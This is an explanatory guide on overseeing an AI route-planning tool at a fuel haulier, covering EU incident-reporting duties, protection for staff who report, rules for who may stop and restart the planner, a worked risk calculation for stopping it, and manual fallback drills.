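Article 73 has nominally applied since 2 August 2026, because the European Union postponed the rules that define high-risk systems but not the article itself. It will probably have little practical effect until those rules start in December 2027. Even then, like the Act's other high-risk duties, it is more likely to cover the haulier's shift software than its route planner. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template, which explain how Article 73 fits with other legal duties.

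Other transport laws already require reports of many accidents, with or without AI:

- **Aviation.** Under Regulation 376/2014, pilots, controllers and certain other staff in the EU have 72 hours to report a listed occurrence. Their employer then has another 72 hours to inform the authority.
- **Rail.** Railways in the EU must tell the national investigating body about serious accidents immediately. The body may also investigate incidents that could have become serious.
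- **Maritime.** EU countries must ensure that their investigating body hears without delay about marine casualties and incidents, including events that only endangered a ship.
- **Road.** Hauliers have no comparable general system. Under ADR, though, the haulier must make sure that the authority receives a report of a serious dangerous-goods accident, such as a large petrol spill, within a month.

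Transport companies should add a question to their incident forms about whether anyone was following an AI recommendation, and a space for the number of the log entry. A form that covers only what happened to the vehicle won't show that a recommendation was involved.

EASA's *AI for Safety Data Management* calls occurrence reporting enormously effective and part of the reason aviation is so much safer than in the 1970s. It also links some of the recent growth in reports to Regulation 376/2014. The number of reports can therefore rise because people are reporting more, even if flying is no more dangerous. The haulier should expect a similar rise when it introduces a simple reporting form.

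#### Protecting the people who report

The FAA runs confidential reporting programmes for air traffic controllers and technicians, and combines the controllers' reports with similar ones from airlines. Confidentiality is harder at a haulier with two dispatchers, where everyone can guess who wrote a report. A union representative or an outside safety adviser could collect reports and pass on the general pattern, but the haulier will mostly have to rely on a written promise not to punish honest mistakes. ITF, which has an interest in the matter as a federation of transport unions, calls worker representation one of the most effective ways to identify and prevent risk.

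EU law on whistle-blowers protects workers who report breaches of transport safety rules, and companies with 50 or more workers must provide an internal channel for such reports. But a dispatcher who reports that the wind speed is easy to overlook isn't reporting a breach, so the haulier's own promise should cover this kind of report. The safety manager should also tell the dispatcher what happened as a result, because people soon stop reporting if nobody answers.

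### Stop and restart rules

During a storm, a dispatcher shouldn't have to work out who is allowed to switch the planner off. The haulier writes the rules in advance and puts a name and a deputy beside each role:

| What happens | What to stop | Who can stop it | Who can restart it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data feed or the rule check fails | Recommendations that depend on it | The software or any dispatcher | The supervisor, once it has worked for an hour |
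| A hazardous route reaches a driver | The planner for that road and type of vehicle | Any dispatcher | The safety manager, after a tested fix |
| The weekly count reaches four | The planner for the kinds of trip involved, or for all trips if there is no pattern | The safety manager | The safety manager, after tests with new cases |
| The software changes without notice | All recommendations | Any dispatcher | The safety manager, after the tests for that change |
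| A route may have contributed to a death or serious injury | All recommendations | Any dispatcher | The managing director, on the safety manager's written advice |

A dispatcher can stop the planner without permission, because one who has to argue for stopping it will wait too long. Restarting it requires evidence and the approval of someone more senior. The planner should return in stages, starting with a few days of shadow running and then ordinary trips in calm weather. If nobody can find the cause, the haulier can restart the planner as long as every trip similar to the ones that went wrong is fully checked.

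The FAA has a similar rule for risks that turn out higher than predicted. Staff notify the *risk acceptor*, the manager who signed for the risk. That manager can accept the higher level or reconvene the safety panel to look for more safeguards, but either choice requires a revised document and new signatures.

Accepting a slightly higher risk each year could eventually make a poor system look normal. The FAA sets an upper limit by forbidding managers to accept any risk it classes as high. The haulier needs a fixed limit too, such as the number of dangerous trips it judged acceptable before the trial.

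### The cost of stopping

Switching the planner off carries its own risk, because people make mistakes when they plan by hand. In the earlier example, dispatchers who had used the planner for a year sent out 15 hazardous trips a year with it and 26 a year after the haulier took it away. Stopping a planner that is working properly for a week would add (26 − 15) / 50 = 0.22 hazardous trips.

If a fault has quadrupled the planner's errors and the dispatchers miss the same share as before, they would send out 60 hazardous trips a year. Stopping for a week would then prevent (60 − 26) / 50 = 0.68 hazardous trips. If *p* is the probability that the fault is real, stopping is the safer choice when 0.68*p* is greater than 0.22(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 24%.

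The weekly alarm can provide that much evidence. If such a fault is present in 2% of weeks, the chance that an alarm at four is real is:

(0.02 × 0.57) / (0.02 × 0.57 + 0.98 × 0.019) = 38%

The alarm is still more likely to be false than real, but the haulier should stop the planner because a real fault would do more harm than an unnecessary stop.

These figures do not include the loss of capacity. The dispatchers can plan only 84 trips a day by hand, or 280 with the book of standard routes. Fewer trips mean fewer accidents for the haulier, but filling stations could run out of fuel, and some customers might turn to a carrier with worse checks. The haulier may be able to avoid much of this by stopping the planner only for the trips that the fault affects.

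Whether the planner or the manual fallback is safer can also depend on the weather. In the trial example with 200 difficult trips, dispatchers chose 12 hazardous routes by hand and 18 with the planner, so the fallback was safer in storms and closures. But dispatchers in that trial had enough time for each trip, which they wouldn't have in a real storm unless the haulier held lorries back.

### Practice without the planner

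Regular practice makes the fallback safer. Aviation professionals surveyed by EASA (2025) were concerned about losing skills as AI takes over tasks. The formula that Bridges and colleagues use for chemical plants gives a rough idea of how often to practise. It multiplies the probability of an error by about 12 for a quarterly task, by 6 for a monthly one and by 2.6 for a weekly one.

Each dispatcher could therefore plan ten trips by hand on one quiet morning a week, which takes 100 minutes. The rule check tests these routes as usual, and the dispatcher then compares them with the planner's. The haulier also learns from the results how often hand-planned routes are currently hazardous, which it needs to know when deciding whether to stop the planner.

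Twice a year, the dispatchers should work through a recorded storm in the simulator with the planner off and the phones ringing, because practice in calm weather doesn't prepare them for a storm. Once a year, on a quiet day with an extra dispatcher, the haulier should switch the planner off during live operations to measure how long it takes to reach every driver and check whether the printed book of standard routes is up to date.

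If practice reduced the hazardous trips that dispatchers send out by hand from 26 a year to 20, an unnecessary stop would do less harm. The haulier could then justify stopping the planner when the chance of a real fault was 11%, instead of 24%.
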